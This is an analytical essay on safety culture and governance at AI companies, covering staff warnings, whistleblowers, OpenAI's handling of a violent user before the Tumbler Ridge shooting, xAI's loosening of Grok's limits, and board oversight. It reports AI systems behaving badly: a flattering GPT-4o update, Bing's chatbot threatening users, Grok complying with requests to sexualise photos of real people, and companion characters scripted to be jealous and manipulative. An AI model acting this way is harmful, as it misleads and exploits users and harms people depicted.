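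Without a common rate of harm, nobody can repeat the factory studies on AI companies. Even with one, there are too few companies, because a study would need about 134 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.24. Researchers could compare product teams instead, but they would have to work out which team was responsible for each harm, and several teams usually shape the same chatbot.

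Vaughan's and Rasmussen's accounts therefore apply better to software companies than the correlations do. Both accounts describe people working under pressure with incomplete information, which is as common in software as in shipping.

### What companies say and what they do

AI companies often compare themselves to hazardous industries. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 public texts about safety from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by July 2025. Anthropic likened AI testing to radiation monitoring at nuclear plants and test flights for new aircraft. An important difference is that an aircraft manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before its new model can carry passengers, while these companies were largely deciding for themselves when a chatbot was ready.

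De and colleagues found that the texts presented safety as a responsibility shared among companies, users, governments and civil society, but were vague about who would answer for actual harm. INSAG, by contrast, wanted each person's safety duties written down, with no gaps, overlaps or "problems of shared responsibilities". Sharing responsibility is sensible for some risks, since a company can't stop everyone determined to misuse its product. It makes less sense when an updated model's flattery leads someone to leave his job, because only the company chose to release the update.

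The researchers read only public texts, so they could describe the companies' stated values but not measure the gap between those values and what staff do. Schein's method requires both. In one of those texts, OpenAI wrote, "We work hard to prevent foreseeable risks before deployment", but its April 2025 launch review had no test for sycophancy. That doesn't make the statement false, because people can work hard and still miss something. OpenAI's decision to launch despite its testers' objections is better evidence of its values, because listening to the testers would have meant giving up a popular update.

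Executives who find such a gap may not be able to fix the culture directly. Kroll and colleagues caution that "Culture is not an operating system", following the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for treating it as something to install. A strong safety culture can make it normal for a junior engineer to object to a launch, but whether the objection stops the launch depends on whether the company has already decided to give up revenue for safety.

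An official critic has limited influence, because coworkers can tell when someone is objecting only to fill the role. Kroll and colleagues recommend involving sceptics in development, but they cite experiments in which people who merely played devil's advocate had little effect.

Their paper argues from past disasters and has no new measurements of AI companies, and they acknowledge that researchers have not yet established which governance practices make AI safer. Some of their evidence about culture is also thin. They report that a chief operating officer of Meta named her conference room "Only Good News". The name may have discouraged people from bringing her problems, or it may have been a joke that everyone ignored.

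### Is culture only a label?

One objection to blaming disasters on safety culture is that almost any company looks careless once investigators know what went wrong. They can cite a memo that executives disregarded as evidence of a bad culture, even though it was one of hundreds the executives had to weigh at the time. The term "weak safety culture" may therefore only label the failure without explaining it.

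The idea of safety culture began with Chernobyl, but the accident is a difficult case for its supporters. INSAG diagnosed a poor safety culture when it believed that operators had broken several rules. After learning that some of those rules had not existed, it kept the diagnosis and extended it to the rest of the Soviet nuclear industry. It also assumed that practices at Chernobyl were typical of Soviet plants. If they were, plants that never exploded had the same culture. *Three Decades after Chernobyl* reports that writing about the accident still rarely reflects the later evidence about the operators.

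Attributing a failure to culture can also let powerful people avoid some of the blame. Meta employees said Mark Zuckerberg made the decision to reject parental controls for AI characters. If they were right, an inquiry that blamed the company's culture would spread responsibility over thousands of people who had no say in that decision.

Some signs of a weak safety culture are visible before anything goes wrong, which is the best reply to the objection that such judgments rely on hindsight. A 1975 accident at a reactor near Leningrad exposed weaknesses in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, but the Chernobyl staff never learned what had caused it. From that and the uncorrected control rods, an inspector could have concluded years before 1986 that the industry handled bad news poorly. The factory studies that measured safety climate before accidents occurred also avoid hindsight, and they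 found a modest relationship between the two.

AI companies could submit to a similar test. Independent assessors would rate the safety culture of each product team, seal the ratings, and compare them with injuries to users a year or two later. They would have to allow for the type of product, because a companion chatbot will probably be linked to more suicides than a spreadsheet assistant even if its team is more careful. If the ratings did not improve on predictions based on product type alone, the sceptics would have a strong case.

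### Signs of a strong or weak culture

The most informative signs are things that a company would find costly to fake. Several of those below adapt INSAG's questions for nuclear plants.

| What to examine | Evidence of a strong culture | Evidence of a weak culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch dates | The company has delayed popular features because of possible harm to users. | Tests get shorter as the launch date approaches. |
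| Test limits | Staff set the limit before the test and record the reason for any exception. | Executives decide what counts as a pass after seeing the score. |
| Promotions | Staff can name a manager whose record on safety helped or hurt her career. | Managers who increase usage win promotion whatever problems they leave behind. |
| Near misses | Staff report and study faults that hurt nobody. | Investigations begin when a journalist calls. |
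| Known faults | The company fixes serious faults before adding features that could make them worse. | The list of unresolved faults grows with each release. |
| Bad news from elsewhere | Teams test their own products for faults found at rival companies. | Teams assume that a rival's problem can't happen to them. |

None of these signs is conclusive. A rise in reported near misses may mean that the product is getting worse or that staff have become more willing to speak up. Running the same tests every month can help the company tell which. If reports double while test results stay level, staff have probably become more open. Executives may also attribute a delay to caution when it has another cause, such as a shortage of computing power.

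Having no delays at all is more revealing. Suppose a company launches 30 features a year, one in ten has a serious fault, and the launch review catches every one. The company would have only about a 4% chance of going a year without a safety delay. Outsiders seldom hear about delays, so the company would have to publish the number for them to check. If it reported none for three years, either its engineers had built 90 features without a serious fault, its reviewers had missed the faults, or someone had launched the faulty features anyway.

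## How staff warnings are heard, ignored or punished

A launch review can catch a fault only if someone reports it, and the first person to notice is often junior to everyone who could stop the launch. That person's warning has to pass through several stages and can fail at any of them.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Someone sees a sign of harm and recognises it. | The company isn't looking for that harm, or the person who sees it doesn't know that it matters. |
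| Writing it down | She describes what she saw and how often. | She has an impression but no numbers, or lawyers have warned staff to be careful what they write. |
| Raising it | She tells someone who can investigate. | She expects to look difficult, or to change nothing. |
| Escalation | A manager passes the warning up unchanged. | The manager softens it or keeps it. |
| Decision | Someone with authority accepts, reduces or refuses the risk. | Nobody knows whose decision it is, or the person deciding also has a growth target. |
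| Record | The company notes what it decided and why. | The next team to meet the problem starts again from nothing. |

If a warning has an 80% chance of getting through each of the first four steps, it will reach the decision-maker only 41% of the time. A hotline that made any one of those steps perfect would raise the figure to 51%, so a company that changed nothing else would still lose about half its warnings.

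### Why people keep quiet

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School compared eight hospital units, expecting the better-led ones to make fewer drug errors. Instead, they had higher recorded error rates. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then observed the units, and found that nurses discussed mistakes openly in some and hid them for fear of blame in others. The better-led units were probably reporting more of their errors rather than making more. Eight units is a small sample, but the finding should worry executives who are reassured by hearing no complaints.

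Edmondson defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company and had people outside the teams rate their work. Members of psychologically safer teams were more likely to ask for help and discuss errors, and teams that did so got better ratings. The surveys can't show whether safety or success came first, since succeeding may make people feel safer.

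Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively, for instance as a complainer. About a quarter thought that speaking up would be useless, and slightly fewer feared punishment. A rule against firing people who speak up would therefore address only one of the less common reasons for silence.

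Detert and Edmondson, in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), found that employees follow rules no boss has ever stated, such as never going over the boss's head and not raising a problem without solid data or a solution. The second rule suits a chatbot company less well than a factory, because the early evidence of a chatbot's harm may be a handful of odd conversations. OpenAI's Model Behavior team broke this rule when it objected to a GPT-4o update that merely "felt off", but the company gave more weight to an A/B test.

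These studies rely on people's own accounts, and most of the concerns they cover were not about safety. But they help correct the impression left by the famous cases, in which somebody always spoke up.

### OpenAI and Replika

OpenAI's first argument about companion chatbots was over Replika, another company's product. In 2020, Replika was one of the developers buying access to OpenAI's language model. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common. Use of Replika grew rapidly during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers examined it more closely.

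OpenAI employees argued in memos and on Slack about emotional manipulation. Gretchen Krueger, whose own tests of the model had produced disturbing answers, was among those who thought it risky to let Replika use it. Others replied that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. That was a serious argument, since many people presumably enjoyed their companions and came to no harm. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for "adult content". It isn't clear which company ended the arrangement or how much the warnings contributed.

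The new policy dealt with sex, but much of the concern had been about dependence, so a company could comply and still build a chatbot that users came to depend on. When OpenAI launched its own chatbot two years after the debate, nobody had developed a test for dependence. Staff discussed manipulation again in 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, threatened users and told a journalist that it loved him. OpenAI didn't study its own users' emotional attachment until the autumn of 2024.

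Because of the memos, Krueger's later claim that some harm "was foreseen" doesn't have to rest on her memory alone. Staff noticed the risk, wrote it down and raised it, and the company changed a policy, but the written record didn't lead it to apply the lesson to the next product. OpenAI lost one customer, Replika, whereas limiting users' attachment to ChatGPT could have reduced the use of its main product.

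### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had restricted and altered research on harm to children. They were among six current and former employees who had given Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Their evidence mostly concerned virtual-reality headsets, and Sattizahn said he had never worked on Meta's chatbots. The evidence is relevant to AI features because it describes how one of the largest AI companies treated staff whose job was to look for harm.

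In *Hidden Harms* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, Savage testified that she was the first researcher Meta had dedicated to studying whether its virtual-reality software was safe for children. Meta hired her for that work in 2022, eight years after it bought the headset maker Oculus. She had seen children encounter bullying, sexual solicitation and pornography, but she couldn't tell the senators what percentage of children did, because "Meta would not allow me to conduct this research." A lawyer scrutinised all her work. She said Meta told her not to investigate the kinds of harm children were experiencing and made her feel she would risk her job by pressing the matter.

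Both witnesses said controls had tightened after 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress and the press internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. Meta told researchers that the new rules were meant to protect them from being part of a future leak. Sattizahn described research in Germany that found adults demanding sex acts and nude photographs from underage users, and said Meta ordered his team to erase the evidence. *Google's Slap on the Wrist, New Meta Whistleblowers Make Waves*, a newsletter from the campaign group the Tech Oversight Project, summarises a *Washington Post* investigation of one such order. A teenager had told researchers that adults had repeatedly propositioned his brother, who was under ten, and managers had the record deleted.

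Meta denied the allegations. Its spokeswoman Dani Lever said the researchers had stitched a few examples together "to fit a predetermined and false narrative". She said that if a company collects information from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent, privacy law requires the company to delete it, and that Meta had no blanket ban on research about children that young. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said Meta had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Meta also said its lawyers never edited results.

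In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) replied that the team had not interviewed the child or collected anything that would identify him, and that the mother had consented. He wrote that he and the other whistleblowers had carried out many of the 180 studies themselves. He also said they had alleged that lawyers decided which questions researchers could ask and what the reports could say, not that there was a total ban.

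Stone's figure of 180 approved studies doesn't refute that allegation, because a company could approve them all and still remove the most damaging question from each. The privacy defence is stronger, since a lawyer could reasonably worry that anyone who knows who the mother is could identify her child. But that would justify removing the names, not the finding that adults were propositioning a boy under ten. The claim about editing should be easy to settle by comparing drafts from before and after legal review to see who changed what.

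Meta may also have punished Sattizahn for objecting. Senator Chuck Grassley told the hearing that Meta rated Sattizahn as exceeding expectations in March 2023, that Sattizahn told his managers in October that the company was breaking a children's privacy law, and that it fired him six months later. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove retaliation, and Grassley didn't explain Meta's reasons. Even if the dismissal had nothing to do with the complaint, colleagues who knew only those dates would probably have concluded that Meta fired him for complaining.

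### The Tumbler Ridge account

In the third case, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, and OpenAI's automated system flagged her account for human review. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

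OpenAI agrees with most of this. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, confirmed the flag, the review and the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the attack. She wrote that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the name became public.

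Accounts differ on who decided against a referral. The Decoder reports that management did, while Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), drawing on the same newspaper, reports that the group of employees did. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports a graver allegation from people suing OpenAI. They say that the company's investigators found a credible threat and recommended a referral, but that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled them. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane's role "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they don't yet have direct proof.

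Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. His denial is specific, but it doesn't identify who made the decision. The reviewers may have applied the threshold themselves and reluctantly concluded that the account fell short, in which case the threshold was the problem, or they may have recommended a referral that an executive refused, in which case the problem was the executive's decision.

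A lower threshold for reporting users to the police can also harm people. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 flagged accounts a year and ten belong to people who will attack someone. If the reviewers recognise eight of the ten and wrongly suspect 2% of the others, they will report about 208 people, of whom 200 would have hurt nobody. Some of them will be novelists, and others will be people in distress who may never confide in anyone again after a police visit. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, favours more openness from the companies instead.

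OpenAI seems to have referred few users to the police. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarises a *Journal* report in which employees pressed for more than the usual 15 to 30 referrals a year, while the legal team stressed users' privacy. With 800 million weekly users in 2025, 30 referrals a year would be about one for every 27 million users at most.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible "several months ago", that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June. If the new criteria came into force before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and might have found this one in time, though nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the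 attack. Global News asked exactly when the change took place and got no answer. The minister, Evan Solomon, later said that OpenAI would review old cases, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

In April Altman told the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published the same month, describes the newer process. Trained reviewers look at a flagged conversation in context and pass serious cases on for deeper investigation, where investigators use structured criteria and can consult mental health experts. The process gives a reviewer no way to appeal if she recommends a referral and someone above her refuses. An appeal would have to be quick, perhaps to a second executive within a day.

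The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT to be released on 8 December. The conversations will let outsiders judge how alarming the account looked, but they won't show what staff recommended. The employees' messages to one another would be far more useful for that. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company is contesting the order in court.

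### When a warning becomes evidence

A written warning can help a company prevent an injury, but if the injury happens anyway, it can also help the victim's lawyers prove that the company knew of the risk. Meta's safety staff wrote emails and messages objecting to romantic companions, and two years later news outlets reported those objections. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the company would be safer if staff wrote less or never did the research. Sattizahn says that Meta's lawyers rejected whole studies, telling him it would be "risky" for the company to have the knowledge.

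A company's incentive to investigate a suspected fault depends on what it would cost to fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its companion chatbot encourages teenagers to keep secrets from their parents. A study to find out would cost $1 million. If the fault is real, the company expects to pay $10 million in court if it never looked, and $30 million if it found the fault and did nothing.

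| The company's choice | Expected cost if a fix costs $4 million | Expected cost if a fix costs $24 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't study the problem | $3 million | $3 million |
| Study it and fix any fault | $2.2 million | $8.2 million |
| Study it and do nothing | $10 million | $10 million |

Running the study saves the company money if the fix is cheap, but not if the fix is expensive, perhaps because it makes the companion less popular. The trap therefore mainly affects companies that suspect they wouldn't like the results. A court could weaken it by treating a company that should have run the study as severely as one that ran it and did nothing. Skipping the study would then cost $9 million, and the company would do better to run it and pay for the fix, even at the higher price.

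Some legal advice about how to word findings is sensible. According to the Tech Oversight Project's summary, Meta told researchers to avoid words such as "illegal". A researcher who isn't a lawyer may well be wrong about the law, and "the companion encouraged secrecy in 12 of 200 test conversations" is a more useful warning than "this is illegal". Routing research through lawyers to keep it confidential under attorney-client privilege is harder to defend. Privilege protects requests for legal advice and the replies, but not the underlying facts, and routing research this way can keep the findings from the engineers who need them. Deleting the data is even harder to defend, because nobody can then use it to fix anything.

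A record can also protect a company. Negligence cases turn on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a dated file showing that an engineer fixed a fault within days of a tester reporting it is some of the best evidence of that. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an injury as proof of negligence, so fixing a fault late carries less legal risk than executives may fear. Meta relied on internal messages when it argued that Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

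Partial action probably leaves a company with the worst record. OpenAI's ban shows that its monitoring worked and that people took the account seriously, but plaintiffs can also use it to show when the company knew. If there is no written reason for not calling the police, a jury might assume a bad one. Avoiding written records wouldn't have helped much, since a dozen people had discussed the account and some evidently talked to a newspaper.

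Fear of litigation hasn't stopped all research. OpenAI published a study with MIT on emotional dependence, and later published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, although plaintiffs could quote both.

### Exit agreements, hotlines and the law

Until 2024, employees who left OpenAI with concerns had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* in May 2024 that the company asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company dropped the terms and released former staff from them. Because of a non-disparagement agreement, an arbitrator in 2025 ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director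 at Meta, to stop promoting her critical memoir. Senator Chuck Grassley told a hearing that year that he had written to both companies with concerns that they had tried to silence whistleblowers.

An internal hotline lets employees bypass a manager who wouldn't pass on their warnings. OpenAI set one up that accepts anonymous reports. Such hotlines were built for fraud and harassment, where someone has broken a rule, and they work less well for disagreements about how much risk is acceptable. If lawyers handle the calls, and they and the investigators answer to the same executive, a hotline does little for an investigator who disagrees with that executive, because the complaint may go back to him or her. A hotline that reported to an independent director would be more useful, as long as callers later heard what had happened, since people who think speaking up is futile won't call again if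 nobody replies.

The law mostly protects staff who report lawbreaking or catastrophic risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even the Tumbler Ridge attack, which killed eight people and wounded about 25, would not meet this threshold. Nor would harm to teenagers in separate conversations, however many were affected, because each case would be a separate incident.

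An older California law protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of a statute or regulation. It probably does more for consumer safety, and it covers more conduct each time legislators regulate chatbots. California now requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, so an engineer who reported that her company had none should be protected. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, including breaches of its ban on some manipulative systems that cause significant harm.

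In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers across the American AI industry. As introduced, it would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety or public health, even if no law had been broken. A chatbot that gave suicidal users practical details about suicide methods would seem to qualify. A companion chatbot that made many teenagers slightly lonelier might not, because the danger to each is neither large nor specific. A researcher whose manager ignored evidence of that effect could take it to a journalist, but she would be relying on the journalist to keep her name secret.

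## What chief executives, founders and boards decide

When the product managers and the risk team can't resolve a dispute over a launch, the chief executive usually settles it. The board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and the shareholders elect the board. If the chief executive also holds most of the shareholders' votes, he can replace the directors, so nobody inside the company can overrule him for long.

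Boards rarely vote on individual features because most meet only a few times a year. They influence launches mainly by choosing the chief executive, setting executives' pay and reserving some decisions for themselves.

### Who holds the votes

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 60% of the votes, because he holds most of the special shares, which carry ten votes each instead of one. Meta's directors could vote to stop a feature, but he could then replace them. When staff heard that he had rejected parental controls for AI characters, they had little reason to expect the board to overrule him.

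The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, limited Zuckerberg's control over privacy at Meta. A 2019 settlement required the company to create a board privacy committee of independent directors whom he could not remove on his own. But privacy rules don't necessarily cover other harms, such as a chatbot flirting with a teenager.

Elon Musk's control is greater. xAI was a private company when it bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX absorbed both on 2 February 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. SpaceX filed to go public that May. Its Class B shares have ten votes each and Musk holds 93.6% of them, which helps give him 85.1% of all votes, as investingLive (2026) reported. He is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chair of the board, according to Fortune (2026). He can elect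 every director, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, and New Space Economy (2026) notes that no one else can fire him.

OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The board could dismiss Sam Altman, its chief executive, and a committee of the foundation can stop a release.

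| | Meta | SpaceX, which owns xAI and X | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the directors | Zuckerberg | Musk | The foundation's board |
| What the board can see | Executives' reports, and privacy assessments that go to a committee | Executives' reports, with Musk in the chair | Executives' reports, which also go to the chair of the foundation's safety committee |
| What it can approve | Mainly strategy, senior pay and large deals | Mainly strategy, senior pay and large deals | The same, while the safety committee approves actions on safety and security |
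| What it can stop | Any launch, until Zuckerberg replaces the directors | Any launch, until Musk replaces the directors | Any launch, and the safety committee can halt a release by itself |

### How xAI loosened Grok's limits

The safeguards on xAI's Grok changed within months of Musk's return to the office. The fullest account is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin based on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. In spring 2025, xAI asked the staff who shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual and disturbing material. The reporters obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it.

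Musk left his government post in May and sometimes slept at xAI's offices. Two people said he repeatedly championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok, in meetings. The company had originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's outputs, so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it, but two people said this had changed by the summer. One of them, who worked on the image generator, had often seen requests to "undress" somebody since the spring and estimated from memory that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Even if the true rate was half that, people at xAI were seeing the problem more than six months before it became a scandal.

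Weeks after Musk's arrival, xAI released Ani, a sexualised companion character. Code from Grok's website, which the *Post* verified, included instructions for Ani to expect the user's "undivided adoration" and to be extremely jealous. Another companion had instructions to add a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether staff had designed the manipulative farewells they found in other companion apps, whereas someone at xAI had written these instructions.

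Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people. The teams also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X's filters mostly caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, so they could miss a picture that Grok had just made. In September 2025, workers told Business Insider that they had seen AI-generated child sexual abuse material while working on Grok.

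For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, compares the team's size with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The comparison is a little unfair, because the team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, while a few senior leaders were responsible for product safety and model behaviour. But three of those leaders announced in early December that they were leaving.

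That month xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph of a real person and publish the result there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Vergnolle calls those 23,000 child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the estimate. Some sexualised images of identifiable minors may not be illegal under American law, experts told The Verge, but they can still harm a child whose classmates see them.

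People inside the companies had foreseen this harm, but the evidence doesn't show whether their warnings reached Musk before December. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who appeared in some of the images, says Musk is intimately involved with Grok and used to show her his messages to its engineers. She is in a custody dispute with him and has sued over the images, so her account needs support from someone else. His posts on X are better evidence of what he knew later. In January, while the images were spreading, he appeared to encourage the practice there.

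### The companies' replies and the regulators

X first warned users that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok refused illegal requests, and that xAI fixed any bug that "adversarial hacking" exposed. His denial of knowledge covered only naked images, but an image can sexualise a child without showing nudity.

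xAI then restricted image generation to paying customers, which critics described as charging for the abuse. Later in January, X said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing wherever the law prohibits them, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users of the app could still make such images after the announcement. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. xAI did advertise new safety jobs after the scandal.

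Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period of December, and Musk boasted about its place in the app store rankings. The sexualised images may not have caused the increase, since news coverage alone can increase downloads. But an executive who looked only at downloads and active seconds would have concluded that the month had gone extremely well.

No regulator had ruled on the images by early December 2026. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case on 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, with no finding on illegal content. Ofcom did find that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, but this wasn't directly related to Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is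 greater. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) says the case covers how X handled the risk of the images spreading, but not xAI, which made the tool. California's attorney general has also opened an investigation.

European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". A director who read those reports would not have learned about Grok's risks from them. She argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X or a related system. If the European Commission agrees in its case against X, the main failure will have come before any test or filter, when somebody decided what the risk report would cover.

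### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned five days later after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Lopatto, 2026). A board can't review a launch it doesn't know about, and its power to dismiss the chief executive is weaker when the staff will leave with him.

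The board's Safety and Security Committee became an independent body in September 2024, and Altman left it, according to The Verge. A year later OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not opposing the change. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which gives the committee considerable power on paper:

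- It belongs to the foundation, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives all the information that its directors regularly get.
- It has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
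- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

The committee's power to go beyond OpenAI's thresholds is useful for consumer features, because the thresholds mostly concern catastrophes. A chatbot that makes teenagers dependent could pass them all, and the committee could still stop it. Another clause commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", but doesn't specify any measure or standard.

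Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data had held up others. He said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring. He didn't identify the models in the reported testimony. ChatGPT runs on the company's main models, so a delay could well have affected consumers, but there is no public record of the committee stopping a feature because of emotional dependence, sycophancy or harm to teenagers. There is also no public sign that it reviewed the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, although it already had the authority to do so.

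Whether these rules apply depends on what counts as "safety and security", and OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation or the contract that contains the approval right. Suppose its staff propose a warmer personality that raises daily use by 3% and emotional reliance by 10%. If the company treats this as a safety issue, the directors aren't allowed to consider the revenue and the committee can refuse the change. If the company treats it as a matter of tone, neither rule applies. Whoever classifies the proposal may therefore have more influence over it than the committee.

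The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter said that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*), but they work for the company the committee oversees. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board and the committee. He wrote that he accepted because of the danger of humans losing control of AI (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He adds expertise on that risk, but the committee would need someone else to advise it on how lonely teenagers use chatbots.

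The foundation's directors would also find it hard to act independently. Nine of the 11 sit on the company's board, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*, so the people with the power to remove the company's directors are mostly those directors themselves. Two of them, Altman and Adam D'Angelo, also own shares in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract.

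If OpenAI broke the agreement, California's attorney general could take it to court. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A family harmed by ChatGPT is not a party to the agreement and probably couldn't enforce it.

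### When directors can be liable

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have held since the 1996 *Caremark* case that directors have a duty of oversight. Caremark was a health-care company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders who sue directors for breaching this duty must prove bad faith, not just carelessness. They must show that the directors either made no good-faith effort to set up a system that would bring serious legal risks to their attention, or had such a system and knowingly ignored its warnings.

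*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an example of a strong claim against a board. Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, didn't discuss the subject regularly and didn't require managers to report such problems. The company argued that it followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. Delaware's Supreme Court replied that this described the managers' work and didn't show what the board had done. The court called food safety "mission critical" for the company and let the case continue.

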